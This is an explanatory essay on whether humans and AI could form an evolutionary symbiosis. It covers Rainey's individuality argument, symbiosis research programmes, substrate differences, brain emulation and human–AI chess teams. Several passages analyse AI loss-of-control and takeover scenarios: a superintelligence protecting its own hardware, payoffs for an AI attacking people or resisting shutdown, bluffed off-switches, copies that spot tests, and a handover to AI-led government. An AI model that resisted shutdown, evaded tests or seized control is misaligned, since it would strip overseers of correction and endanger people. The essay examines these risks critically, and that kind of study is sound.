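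Rainey thinks it very unlikely that human groups will become like beehives. A hive produces new hives that resemble it, but human societies don't reproduce this way, and people would have strong reasons to break rules that disadvantaged them. He thinks a union between humans and AI could form far more easily.

Natural selection can act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, retention and differential fitness. Shared benefit does not provide retention, because it does not make new pairs resemble the old ones. Suppose half of all families use an assistant that leads them to raise three children, and the other half use one that leads them to raise two. If children inherit their parents' assistant, 60 per cent of the next generation will have the first kind, and about 88 per cent will after five generations. If children instead pick one of the two at random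 with equal odds, the share stays at 50 per cent. The first assistant helps families equally in both cases, but selection favours the pair only when its parts are inherited together.

*Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* describes the same condition for microbes. If partners pass to the next generation together more often than expected by chance, selection may favour the pair over individuals living alone, even if neither partner lives inside the other.

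Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each child. The contents would include algorithms that had adapted to the parent through years of use, so these adaptations could pass to children without entering human genes. Parents already do something similar when they hand down an old phone with its apps and data. At first the device would depend on people much more than they depended on it, but Rainey expects selection on human-device pairs to make people increasingly dependent too.

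He also asks whether a child should inherit an assistant from one parent or both, and suggests, by analogy with mitochondria, that one would work better. If mitochondria came from both parents, the two lines would compete inside the child, and a harmful line could spread by outcompeting the other. Two inherited assistants might similarly compete for control of the child's decisions.

Rainey uses the term "scaffold" for a rule that imposes inheritance from outside, and an experiment in his paper shows how one works. Researchers mixed two strains of a bacterium, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they chose the 30 communities with the most even mix and used two samples from each to start new communities. The other 30 died out. In a comparison group, the researchers chose the survivors at random. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green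 strain had taken over the comparison group, but the communities selected for an even mix still contained both strains.

The experiment shows that selection on whole communities can overcome competition within them, but not that the strains became one organism. Rainey expects further selection to favour cells that interact to preserve the mix of strains, and mathematical models suggest that such interactions could persist after the scaffold has gone.

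The timescale makes this hard to apply to people. The 35 rounds took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take about 900 years. In reply to a related objection, that AI is no different from a hammer, Rainey points out that AI can learn from its user and respond immediately. This could make people dependent on AI within a lifetime, but that dependence would come from learning and wouldn't require humans and AI to evolve as a unit.

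Commercial AI also weakens inheritance. If a company replaces everyone's assistant with the same new model each year, little of what parents passed on may survive. A government or religious group could also rewrite the inherited contents to serve its own ends, which Rainey regards as a serious danger. Human-AI pairs would then be more like livestock bred by someone else than new individuals that control their own reproduction.

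### Which partner would be in control

Rainey and Hochberg (2025) extend the argument in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, claiming that growing interdependence could turn humans and AI into one individual on which selection acts as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI acts as the informational hub. In a cell, the nucleus is the informational hub and the mitochondria supply the energy, so humans would correspond to the mitochondria.

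In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) accepts this implication. Which partner existed first makes no difference to the evolutionary process, and humans could end up in an "essential but subordinate role" even though they built the AI. An "autogenic" transition begins with something a lineage produces itself. Rainey's clearest biological example of a lineage producing a new one is transmissible cancer. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have escaped from the animals in which they arose and now evolve on their own as parasites, spreading from host to host.

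The paper describes three routes for AI:

- A lasting AI infrastructure could change which people have the most children, without itself reproducing.
- AI systems could copy themselves and evolve separately, then form partnerships with people.
- Families could pass AI systems from parents to children as part of their upbringing.

Today's large language models fit the first route, because companies retrain and update them. Such systems could greatly affect human evolution, but human–AI pairs would still not produce new pairs that resembled the originals. The second route begins with the kind of ecosystem Müller and colleagues fear, and the partners would need ways to punish or exclude cheats. Rainey proposed the third route in 2023.

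Businesses might provide a faster route than families. Companies compete, but they don't ordinarily produce copies of themselves. If an AI system stored a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, the owners could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that were copied most reliably, and firms might keep the employees who followed the system's instructions. Since a new branch can open within months, this selection could proceed faster than human generations. It would act on arrangements of people and software rather than on families, and employees could still leave if they had somewhere else to go.

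The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognise such a transition and does not predict that it will happen. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, his 2023 paper, appeared in a journal issue whose introduction calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the issue's other topics.

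A pair can evolve as a unit without thinking as one, a distinction Shi (2026) draws in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg. For example, a navigation app may become indispensable to a driver without becoming part of the driver's mind. Shi's highest level of cognitive integration would require a person and an AI to maintain and revise shared memories of events and use them across many activities. Shi describes this level as "not established".

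### Hybrid cognition and the pair as a unit

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) classifies human–AI pairs by how the person and the machine interact. In an instrumental hybrid, a person directs a limited tool such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In a cooperative hybrid, the AI has its own wide range of behaviour, and the partnership lasts only while the two sides' goals and behaviour remain compatible. In an integrated hybrid, perception and decisions are spread across the person and the machine, as they might be with some future brain implants.

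In an integrated hybrid, close contact between people and AI helps people catch errors quickly if they can monitor and correct the joint system, but makes the errors worse if they can't. For example, an isolated person might become attached to a chatbot that always agrees with them, so that each conversation strengthens a delusion. Solé and colleagues stress that this can happen to people of any intelligence.

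They call this badly regulated hybrid a humanbot. Solé (2017) introduced the term in *Rise of the humanbot* for people and robots whose shared memories had become entangled. For example, a robot might remember the past of an owner with dementia, so that losing the robot would mean losing part of the owner's life story. The robot would not need to be intelligent for the owner to become strongly attached to it, since people have already held funerals for their Sony AIBO robot dogs. But such a pair leaves no similar pair behind when the owner dies, so it can be closely integrated without being an evolutionary individual.

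The 2026 paper also explains why an AI may have less at stake than its human partner. It defines agency by how much a system's own choices matter to its continued existence:

A = |∂J/∂π|

Here π is the system's policy, or way of choosing actions, and J is its expected distance from breakdown, summed over a period of time. Agency is high if changing the policy has a large effect on J. An animal that stops looking for food will starve, so its agency is high. Developers can copy, pause or restart an AI system regardless of what it does, so its agency is usually low. Unlike a mitochondrion, which dies with its cell, an AI with a backup elsewhere could survive the death of its human partner.

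Solé and colleagues think that close integration between people and AI could lead selection to act on how well the two perform together. At present, people adapt to AI, and developers use what they learn from users to improve the next version. This would become Darwinian coevolution only if AI systems gained agency of their own and evolved autonomously. Even then, a stable joint individual would need ways to align the partners' incentives and suppress conflict between them. Solé and colleagues warn that without these, people could become harmfully dependent or lose their autonomy.

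### Research programmes that aim at symbiosis

Some researchers want to prepare for symbiosis. Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, assumes that humans will probably be unable to control a superintelligence. He expects any superintelligence that lasts to protect its own software and hardware, and asks how people could survive alongside it while keeping as many of their present values as possible.

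Under Yamakawa's programme, researchers would study what motivates a superintelligence, try to influence it in humanity's favour, and help people adapt. The first part includes simulating societies of AI systems to see whether concern for others develops. The second includes building ways to attack a superintelligence, or pretending to have hidden off-switches. Yamakawa warns that such threats could destroy trust. A bluff would also be hard to maintain, because a superintelligence could read the paper that proposes it.

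*The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), which Yamakawa announced that June, turns the research proposal into a public campaign that asks people to endorse a future in which humans and AIs live together and protect each other's well-being. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes four practical aims he set out at a meeting the following month. AI systems would develop ethics favourable to humanity, and friendly AIs would restrain dangerous ones, like an immune system. A treaty would commit humans and AIs to joint defence. Decentralised human groups would guide a transition from human-led to shared and finally AI-led government.

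Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, leave more authority with humans. They argue that teaching a superintelligence fixed human values would not be enough, and that humans and AI should develop the values of a shared society together. They want to combine external oversight with an AI whose self-awareness and empathy lead it to consider people's welfare without being told to.

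| Programme | What it asks of humans | What it asks of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yamakawa's research programme | To study superintelligence, decentralise society and adapt their institutions | To care about all intelligent life |
| *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* and its four aims | To protect AIs' well-being and eventually accept AI-led government | To protect human well-being and restrain dangerous AIs |
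| Super Co-alignment, by Zeng and colleagues | To let their values develop while keeping the final decision | To understand people, put their well-being first and accept correction |

One difficulty with Super Co-alignment is that if AI helps to shape human values, people's approval becomes weaker evidence that the AI is behaving well, because it may have persuaded them to want what it was already doing. Zeng and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want human oversight as well as empathy, because an AI that understands people's beliefs and feelings could use this to deceive them. But they also expect a superintelligence to be beyond direct human supervision, and having the final decision protects people only if they understand what they are deciding.

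The manifesto's programme calls for mutualism, so people would need something to offer AIs. In 2024, Yamakawa suggested they could offer labour, culture that AIs could draw on for their own ethics, and knowledge, such as the records of human games from which the Go program AlphaGo first learned. But these contributions can lose their value. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat an earlier version 100 games to none. Yamakawa also proposes estimating when a superintelligence would stop needing humans.

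He answered at the 2025 meeting that biological societies have become robust over a very long time, with plenty of redundancy and many ways to recover, and that AIs could use them as a model. But an AI might need to study a model only once. People would be useful for longer as a backup. If a solar storm disabled most electronics, for instance, people might be able to restart the machines. This gives an AI some reason to keep skilled people alive, but perhaps only a few thousand of them, and only until it could build a backup that suited it better.

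Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who spoke at the same meeting, argued that tools can be symbiotic partners too. Professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, study with programs that beat every human, and the game attracts more attention than ever. But that attention comes from human spectators, so the example doesn't show that the machines would value people.

### Whether coexistence requires solved alignment

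One reader of the manifesto objects that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would first require solving the alignment or control problem, because otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something people considered catastrophic. Another reader replies that the manifesto supports more work on alignment and control and does not assume an equal relationship. This reader thinks the manifesto is also meant for cases where control fails and the superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully misaligned.

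The reply is right that losing control is different from facing an enemy. Young children don't control their parents, but most parents care for them. A superintelligence that nobody could overrule might still care somewhat about people, or need them for a time. Research on communication, resilient institutions and fair terms could help in these cases.

The objection is much stronger when an AI is indifferent to people and doesn't need them, because it would have no reason to keep a treaty that nobody could enforce. Several of the programmes' proposals also depend on at least partial success with alignment. Guiding AIs towards ethics favourable to humanity is an alignment problem, and an immune system made of AIs works only if most of them are trustworthy. Symbiosis research is therefore partly alignment research, and it offers little protection if alignment fails completely.

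Preparation can still be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. To take invented figures, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence will be partly aligned and beyond control, and that preparation raises the chance of human survival in that case from 40 to 50 per cent. Preparation then improves humanity's overall chance of survival by 3 percentage points, even if it achieves nothing in any other case.

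The same reasoning supports only some parts of the programmes. Stronger institutions and a better understanding of AI would be useful even if humans kept control. Moving to AI-led government could give up control that humans would otherwise have kept, and they might be unable to reverse the move. Preparing for a loss of control is sensible, but the need to prepare is not a reason to surrender control early.

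### Whether humans and AI must become one organism

A more ambitious argument holds that humans and AI have to form a single organism, because no other relationship that leaves people with a meaningful role would last. The argument considers four alternatives:

- Open conflict ends when one side wins or both are badly damaged.
- AI that people treat as a controlled tool becomes harder to control, because organisations that give it more freedom outperform those that don't.
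- Isolated AI is of little use, and if people follow its advice, it is no longer isolated.
- Under an AI ruler, people lose their influence and may eventually become dispensable.

The fifth relationship is partnership, in which neither side can act or survive without the other. People could try to create this dependence by requiring human approval before AI systems can move money or use weapons. They could also train AI to need continual human feedback, and support many competing systems so that none becomes dominant. The biological precedents are mitochondria and the nervous system. The nervous system coordinates the body's cells and lasts only if its signals generally keep them alive.

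The argument treats stability and desirability as one test. The objection to conflict and isolation is that they would not last, while the objection to an AI ruler, which might last very well, is mainly that people would lose their influence. Partnership is then the only stable option left partly because the argument has already excluded a stable option that people would dislike.

It also applies competitive pressure unevenly. If companies that give AI more freedom outcompete those that keep it as a tool, they should also outcompete partnerships that wait for human approval. If a partnership takes an hour to approve a decision that an unrestricted AI makes in a second, competition will favour removing the human contribution unless it is worth the delay. A law could prevent this, but an equally effective law might also keep AI under control as a tool, making a single organism unnecessary.

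Species can stay together without merging. Flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them have benefited each other for more than 100 million years as separate organisms. Predators and prey have coexisted for even longer. Stable relationships in nature include mutualism, parasitism and predation, so we can infer little from stability alone about how well either side fares.

An organism can thrive in ways that harm its parts. Tens of billions of cells in an adult human body destroy themselves every day, which helps keep the body healthy. Unlike people, cells have no lives of their own to regret, as far as we know. In the Max Planck Institute's account of his work with Rainey, Hochberg says a human–AI transition would not necessarily be threatening, because past transitions in which organisms lost their autonomy led to "more complex and stable forms of organisation". But complexity and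 stability are properties of the new organism. To judge whether the change was good for people, we would also have to ask whether they were safe and free, and whether they could refuse to take part or leave later.

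## Similarity of substrate

The bacterium that became the mitochondrion was much like its host. Both were living cells made mainly of water and carbon compounds, and both stored their genes in DNA. An AI system has a different substrate, meaning the physical material and machinery on which a mind runs, with the energy and conditions it needs. A mind closer to ours might seem safer to live with, but it can be close to ours in one way and distant in others:

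- It can have similar material and energy needs. Chimpanzees need much the same food, air and warmth as people, but they didn't get their values from us.
- It can be as slow and difficult to copy as a person. A computer can run on electricity, as a data centre does, and still hold knowledge that nobody can move to another machine.
- It can have a similar organisation. A whole brain emulation would reproduce the way a person thinks, but it would need electricity instead of food.
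- Its values can have a similar origin. Language models learn from human writing, though their architecture is unlike the brain's.

### The same environment and the same resources

Two fishing villages on the same lake both want clean water and fish. One village's use of clean water doesn't leave less for the other, so each benefits when the other keeps the water clean. But fish can run short, so a village would compete less with a neighbour that ate something else. A factory on the shore has no use for the fish, but it also has little reason to keep the water clean.

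With AI, the balance between these two effects may depend on how large the AI population becomes. Take the Lotka-Volterra model again, with invented numbers. An AI population with needs unlike ours does nothing for our environment, so human capacity stays at 100, and the competition coefficient is only 0.2. An AI population with needs like ours helps to look after the environment, which raises human capacity to 150, but its greater niche overlap raises the coefficient to 0.5. Human use then settles at these levels:

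| AI capacity | AI with different needs | AI with similar needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 83 | about 133 |
| 200 | about 63 | about 67 |
| 300 | about 42 | 0 |

Having needs similar to AI's helps people while the AI population is small and eliminates them when it is large. This is because the benefit of a well-kept environment is fixed in this example, while each added unit of AI takes a little more. If a larger AI population improved the environment further, people would do better than the table suggests, but there is a limit to how clean a lake can get.

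Humans and AI also need different things from the economy. A power company can sell to people or to data centres, but a hospital can only treat people, so its business depends on people surviving. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* proposes strengthening industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Its author fears that automated industries will eventually be able to sustain one another without people. The author sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict, and a further 35 per cent chance of extinction through losing control of an early AGI. Both figures are personal forecasts.

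A commenter objects that machines can expand so quickly that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny beside them. Another asks how people could keep laws in their favour once they had no economic, political or military power. The author replies that they couldn't, so humans must keep some of that power.

### Landry's common-metabolism thesis

Landry argues that humans and machines need a barrier between them because their chemistry is different. He reasons that agents can only be aligned if they can act, and that acting takes energy, so he bases alignment on metabolism, the way an agent takes in energy and materials and uses them to keep itself going. As a general rule, he claims that two agents' goals will converge over time to the degree that they share a metabolism, and diverge to the degree that they don't. Since machines and living things are built and powered so differently,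 Landry concludes that their goals must diverge.

An agent's energy source is a weak basis for inferring its goals. Every action needs energy, but few goals are about energy. Two people who eat the same meals can want opposite things from their government. Flowering plants live on sunlight and bees live on nectar and pollen, yet they help each other survive.

Natural selection provides a better link between needs and goals. According to *The convergent dynamic we missed*, selection among the components of an AGI favours those whose effects on their surroundings help them persist and multiply. Artificial components need different surroundings from ours, so over a long period an AI population could remake the environment to suit itself, whatever its developers intended. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* adds that humans have some hope of not ruining their environment because they depend on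 it and have seen local societies collapse after damaging theirs. An AI on another substrate would lack this restraint because it could destroy the living world and survive.

Critics mostly dispute another step in this argument, the claim that no AI could control its own components well enough to stop such selection. One points out that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping backups and not working at the limit of their abilities. A supporter of the argument replies that a panel covering an unused door on a Boeing aircraft blew out in flight despite procedures that should have prevented it. But the aircraft landed safely, and regulators grounded others of the same type for inspection. Since the failure was contained, it is weak evidence that errors will build up until nothing can stop them.

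Even if selection does tie goals to needs, similar needs don't guarantee compatible goals. Immanuel Kant repeated a joke in which King Francis I of France says he wants exactly what the emperor Charles V wants, which is to rule Milan.

The article that summarises Landry's barrier argument makes much the same point. It responds to the suggestion that an AI built from carbon nanotubes would have needs more like ours. The article accepts that such an AI would be less toxic, but it would still take up space and materials, and might reduce the oxygen and water around it to protect its parts. The article adds that humans outcompeted chimpanzees, although both are primates. There are now more than 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

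This reply supports Landry's prediction that AI would displace us, but it counts against his rule. If a shared metabolism brought alignment, chimpanzees should be among the animals that people treat best. Dogs are more distantly related to us but have fared much better, because people bred them to be useful and came to like their company.

### Lovelock and the need for a cool Earth

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed Gaia theory, was much more hopeful than Landry about sharing a planet with electronic life. The theory holds that living things, air, oceans and rocks interact in a way that keeps Earth fit for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book *Novacene*, Lovelock (2020) predicted that today's AI would give rise to electronic beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us. He called them cyborgs, though he didn't mean mixtures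 of human and machine. He thought they wouldn't go to war with us, because they would need organic life to keep Earth cool.

In *Novacene*, Lovelock set the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average temperature of 47 °C. Warm seas give off water vapour, which traps heat and causes more water to evaporate. Beyond the limit, this would continue until Earth resembled Venus. In *Gaia's Fever*, he wrote that the air near the surface would probably pass through a stage as supercritical steam, which is neither gas nor liquid and can dissolve rock. Silicon-based machines could not survive that either. Earth's average is now about 15 °C, and Lovelock thought it very unlikely to come near 47 °C in the imaginable future, though he suspected that 30 °C might be a tipping point.

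If Lovelock is right, an AI that stays on Earth has a reason to look after the climate, but not necessarily people. Plants and algae remove carbon dioxide from the air, while people add it by burning fuel. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he says that humans contribute more through their intelligence than their metabolism, but he expects the cyborgs to be far more intelligent than us. He also says that they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight, in which case they might not need the plants. An Earth that was safe for machines could also be much too hot for us. An average of 28 °C would be 13 degrees warmer than today and still below both of his limits.

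Lovelock claims only that the cyborgs will need us "initially at least". He suggests that they will see us as we see plants, because they will think roughly 10,000 times faster than we do. He also suggests that their scientists may put live humans on display. He finds this reassuring because people visit Kew Gardens to look at plants. Being kept on display is a weaker form of safety than mutual need, because a botanical garden holds only a few specimens of each plant and its staff choose where they grow.

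The argument is weakest for AI that can leave Earth. Lovelock told the interviewer that cyborgs might eventually move somewhere more comfortable, but that nowhere in the Solar System would be better than Earth. That is certainly true for animals, but a machine doesn't need air or an ocean. It needs energy, materials and a way to get rid of heat. In space it can lose heat only by radiation, but a thin black panel that faces the Sun at Earth's distance and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, which ordinary computer chips can tolerate. Earth's main advantage for machines is its existing industry, so an AI's interest in Earth's climate would be strongest while it was still building factories elsewhere and would fade once it had them.

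### Mortal and copyable minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the most important difference between people and AI is that AI can be copied. In his summary for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he says that digital computers perform exactly the same calculation on different hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it means software can outlive the machine it runs on.

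Hinton contrasts this with analog computers that learn to exploit the peculiarities of their own circuits. They could use very little power, but what one learned would be useless in a machine with slightly different circuits and would disappear when the hardware failed. He calls this mortal computation. A newer machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, much as a student learns from a teacher, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

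A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, so digital copies can directly share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. If one copy's data would raise a certain weight by 0.4 and another's would lower it by 0.2, both copies raise it by 0.1. When they do this for every weight, each benefits from data that only the other has seen. If 1,000 copies each studied a different set of 1,000 medical cases, all of them could learn from a million cases. A doctor who saw 20 new patients every working day would need about 200 years to see as many.

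At the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture in June 2025, Hinton said that this makes digital systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. However, averaging works only if the copies have the same architecture and haven't diverged too much. Fast sharing also doesn't ensure that a system learns well from each example. A child learns to speak from perhaps tens of millions of words, while developers train large language models on trillions. Hinton's conclusion that digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge therefore depends on having plenty of data to divide among the copies.

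The AI population can grow faster than the human one because trained models can be copied. A country that wants a thousand more engineers has to wait for people to grow up and study, whereas a company with a trained model can start a thousand copies as soon as it has enough chips. The supply of hardware and electricity then limits the AI population, as in the wage examples.

Substrate also changes what death means. Hinton said in Bristol that digital systems can survive the total destruction of their hardware if their weights are stored somewhere, and that this "may give them a different outlook on life". Backups are also an advantage in bargaining. In the earlier war example, both sides preferred any human share between 30 and 50 to fighting. If backups cut the AI side's war losses from 10 to 2, it would expect 58 from fighting and concede at most 42, so peace would still be possible, but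 on worse terms for people.

Backups could also make peace easier, because switching off an AI system need not be final. In Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, a peaceful AI that humans attack gets 0, while one that fights back gets 1,000. If humans promised to store the system and restart it later, and this raised the payoff for staying peaceful from 0 to 2,000, an AI that expected to be switched off would do better not to fight. If humans left it alone, however, it would still get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful, so storage would not remove the incentive to attack for gain. The AI would also have to believe that people would restart it without changing its goals.

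Agreements are harder to enforce against an AI system that can copy itself. If it signs a contract and then makes a hundred copies, a court has to decide which of them owe the work, and punishing one may not deter the rest. But people can test a copy in thousands of imagined situations before trusting the original, which they can't do with a human business partner. These tests would reveal less if the copy could tell it was being tested.

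Developers could in principle choose mortal hardware, which would make AI systems more like us in how many there were and in what they could lose. But Hinton notes that backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight, scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog machines. A company that built only mortal systems would probably fall behind its competitors, unless savings on electricity made up for the slower learning.

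### How close whole brain emulation is

A whole brain emulation would combine a human mind with a machine's substrate. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from a simulation, which gives the right outputs without necessarily producing them in the same way. An emulation has to reproduce the causes inside the brain at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

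Building a brain emulation requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome) and a computer model that combines them. All three have improved greatly since 2008. Researchers can now record from nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex. They have mapped the complete brains of adult fruit flies. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

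Many of the obstacles are scientific. No method has yet recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. Nobody knows which biological details, such as hormones or the non-neuronal cells called glia, a faithful emulation needs. Wiring maps usually don't show the molecules at each connection, and researchers can't yet work out how a neuron behaves from its shape and connections alone. Computers have run models approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

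In March 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections and produces several behaviours. But a model can produce fly-like behaviour for different reasons than a fly does, so behaviour alone doesn't show that the emulation meets Zanichelli and colleagues' definition. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

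The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published two months later, still puts full emulations of the fruit fly and larval zebrafish three to eight years away, and a human emulation a few decades away. It estimates that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which presents the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain, likewise says that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach". It also shows a dataset that combines electrical activity and wiring from the same zebrafish, a kind of evidence modellers have mostly lacked.

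If human emulation became possible, an emulated person might begin with the original's memories, friendships and moral views. But they would need electricity and chips rather than food, and they could make copies of themselves. In a vote on whether to use land for wheat or solar panels, a million emulations would have a material interest in the solar panels. They might still vote for the wheat because they cared about people with bodies, but that concern might not last once they forgot what hunger was like.

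### Living neurons and brain-inspired AI

Computers made with living neurons have a substrate like ours but a different kind of mind. Researchers grow neurons on a chip that stimulates them with electrical signals and records their response. In 2022, a team led by the company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The neurons need warmth, oxygen and nutrients, and what they learn is lost when they die. But they never had a childhood or a society, so there is no reason to expect them to have human values.

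A shared cell type tells us little about what kind of mind, if any, a system has. Solé and colleagues' map of simple forms of cognition compares systems by their organisation and how they process information, not by what they are made of. It includes neurons on a chip and hybrots, which connect living tissue to sensors, motors and software so that the tissue's activity affects what it senses next. A hybrot's behaviour comes from the tissue and the machine together. Growing conditions also affect how tissue is organised. Small pieces of brain tissue grown in the laboratory usually stay disorganised, but they can form layers like those of the cortex when researchers supply a controlled flow of fluid.

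Engineered living creatures would avoid much of the chemical conflict that worries Landry and his supporters. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, its author asks whether Landry's theory would apply if laboratories engineered such creatures to do the work of advanced AI. A supporter answers that it would not, or only to a limited extent. The supporter still worries about what the creatures would do after people had used them as slaves, and adds that the original problem would return if the creatures moved their minds onto machines.

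Brain-inspired AI uses some of the brain's organisation on chips. The Allen Institute expects this to improve accuracy and learning, and perhaps to save energy. An adult brain uses only about 20 watts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that some people also hope a brain-like architecture would make AI easier to align with human values.

### Whether a human-like mind brings human-like values

That hope is reasonable for a faithful emulation of a kind person, because the emulation would start with that person's values. It is much less reasonable for a system that copies only part of the brain. Engineers are likely to copy whatever makes the brain good at learning, and they could leave out whatever makes people feel guilt, affection or fear of being disliked. The result might learn as efficiently as a person without caring about anyone.

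Having a complete human mind does not guarantee good behaviour, as tyrants have shown. Laws, rivals and old age have limited what tyrants could do, and an emulation that could copy itself and did not age would escape some of those limits. A human-like mind would have the advantage of being easier for people to understand, because we have long experience of how ambition and resentment appear in other people but none with the motives of an unfamiliar kind of mind.

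It is also unclear how much present AI systems differ from us. Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, told the Allen Institute that language models imitate some human behaviour without using the brain's architecture. Hinton said in Bristol that language models understand language much as we do, because they turn words into patterns of features and learn how those features interact. Both could be right, since two systems may represent the meaning of a sentence in similar ways but differ in how they learn, what they remember and what drives them to act.

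Language models learn about values from human writing, and this may matter more than their architecture. But as in the diary example, a model that has learned how considerate people write may behave considerately in situations the writing covers, and hardly any of that writing comes from someone who could run a million copies of themselves or take over a power grid. A model in that position would have little to imitate. An emulated person would face the same unfamiliar situation, but would have the original person's feelings as well as their words.

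### Consciousness and moral regard

How humans and AI systems treat each other may also depend on whether each believes the other can feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how a living body regulates and maintains itself. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's processes are organised, so a good enough emulation of a conscious brain would also be conscious. No experiment has settled whether a system must be alive to be conscious.

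If Seth is right, switching off a language model probably harms nobody, and emulating a dying person's brain would not save that person. A dish of living neurons might deserve more caution than a much cleverer program. If the functionalists are right, an emulated person has as strong a moral claim as the original, and every copy adds another claim. If 10 million people shared an electricity supply equally with 90 million emulations, the people would get a tenth of it. If the emulations felt nothing, the people would have given up nine-tenths of their electricity for no one's benefit. If the emulations were conscious and the people refused to share, they would deprive 90 million conscious beings of electricity.

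An AI system would face the same question about us. It might decide that consciousness requires digital processing, the reverse of Seth's view, and conclude that people feel nothing. An AI that accepted functionalism would have more reason to take human suffering seriously. But believing that others suffer doesn't always lead to treating them well. For example, many people eat pigs even though they believe pigs can suffer.

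## People working with AI systems today

Researchers can measure what people achieve when they work with AI systems, and their results bear on two claims behind the hope for a lasting symbiosis. The first is that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. The second is that the person could still do the work if the system were no longer available.

### What it means for a pair to do better

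Suppose an AI system reads 90 out of 100 X-rays correctly and a doctor reads 80 correctly. The only possible answers are "broken" and "not broken", and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right about 72 X-rays and both wrong about 2. They will disagree about the other 26, and the system will be right about 18 of these. If the doctor settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair will get 85 right, more than the doctor alone but fewer than the system alone. To beat the system, the doctor would have to settle more than 18 of the disagreements correctly, and she could get 18 by always accepting the system's answer.

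*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) defines human augmentation as a person and an AI system together outperforming the person alone, and human–AI synergy as the pair outperforming whichever of the two does better alone. Augmentation gives a doctor a reason to use the system. But a hospital deciding whether to keep the doctor will compare the pair with the system alone. Unless the law or patients require a doctor anyway, the hospital has a reason to pay for both only if there is synergy.

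### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of partnerships between people and AI systems. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, so Kasparov lost much of his advantage.

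In 2005, a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Teams with a human member did better than Hydra, a computer built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several programs on three ordinary computers and looked hardest at the positions where the programs disagreed. They were far weaker players than the grandmasters they beat. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines mattered more than strength at chess.

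No single match shows when people stopped adding strength to chess engines. Teams of people and engines were still competitive with unaided engines in the early 2010s, but by the end of that decade a person who overruled a top engine at normal playing speeds was much more likely to make the move worse than better. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, the best players now draw nearly all their games. A skilled person may still add a little there, but with so many draws it is hard to tell from the results.

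In chess, the human-machine team was therefore the strongest player for perhaps 15 or 20 years after machines overtook the best humans. Licklider expected this kind of interim. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so the interim could be longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

### What hundreds of experiments found

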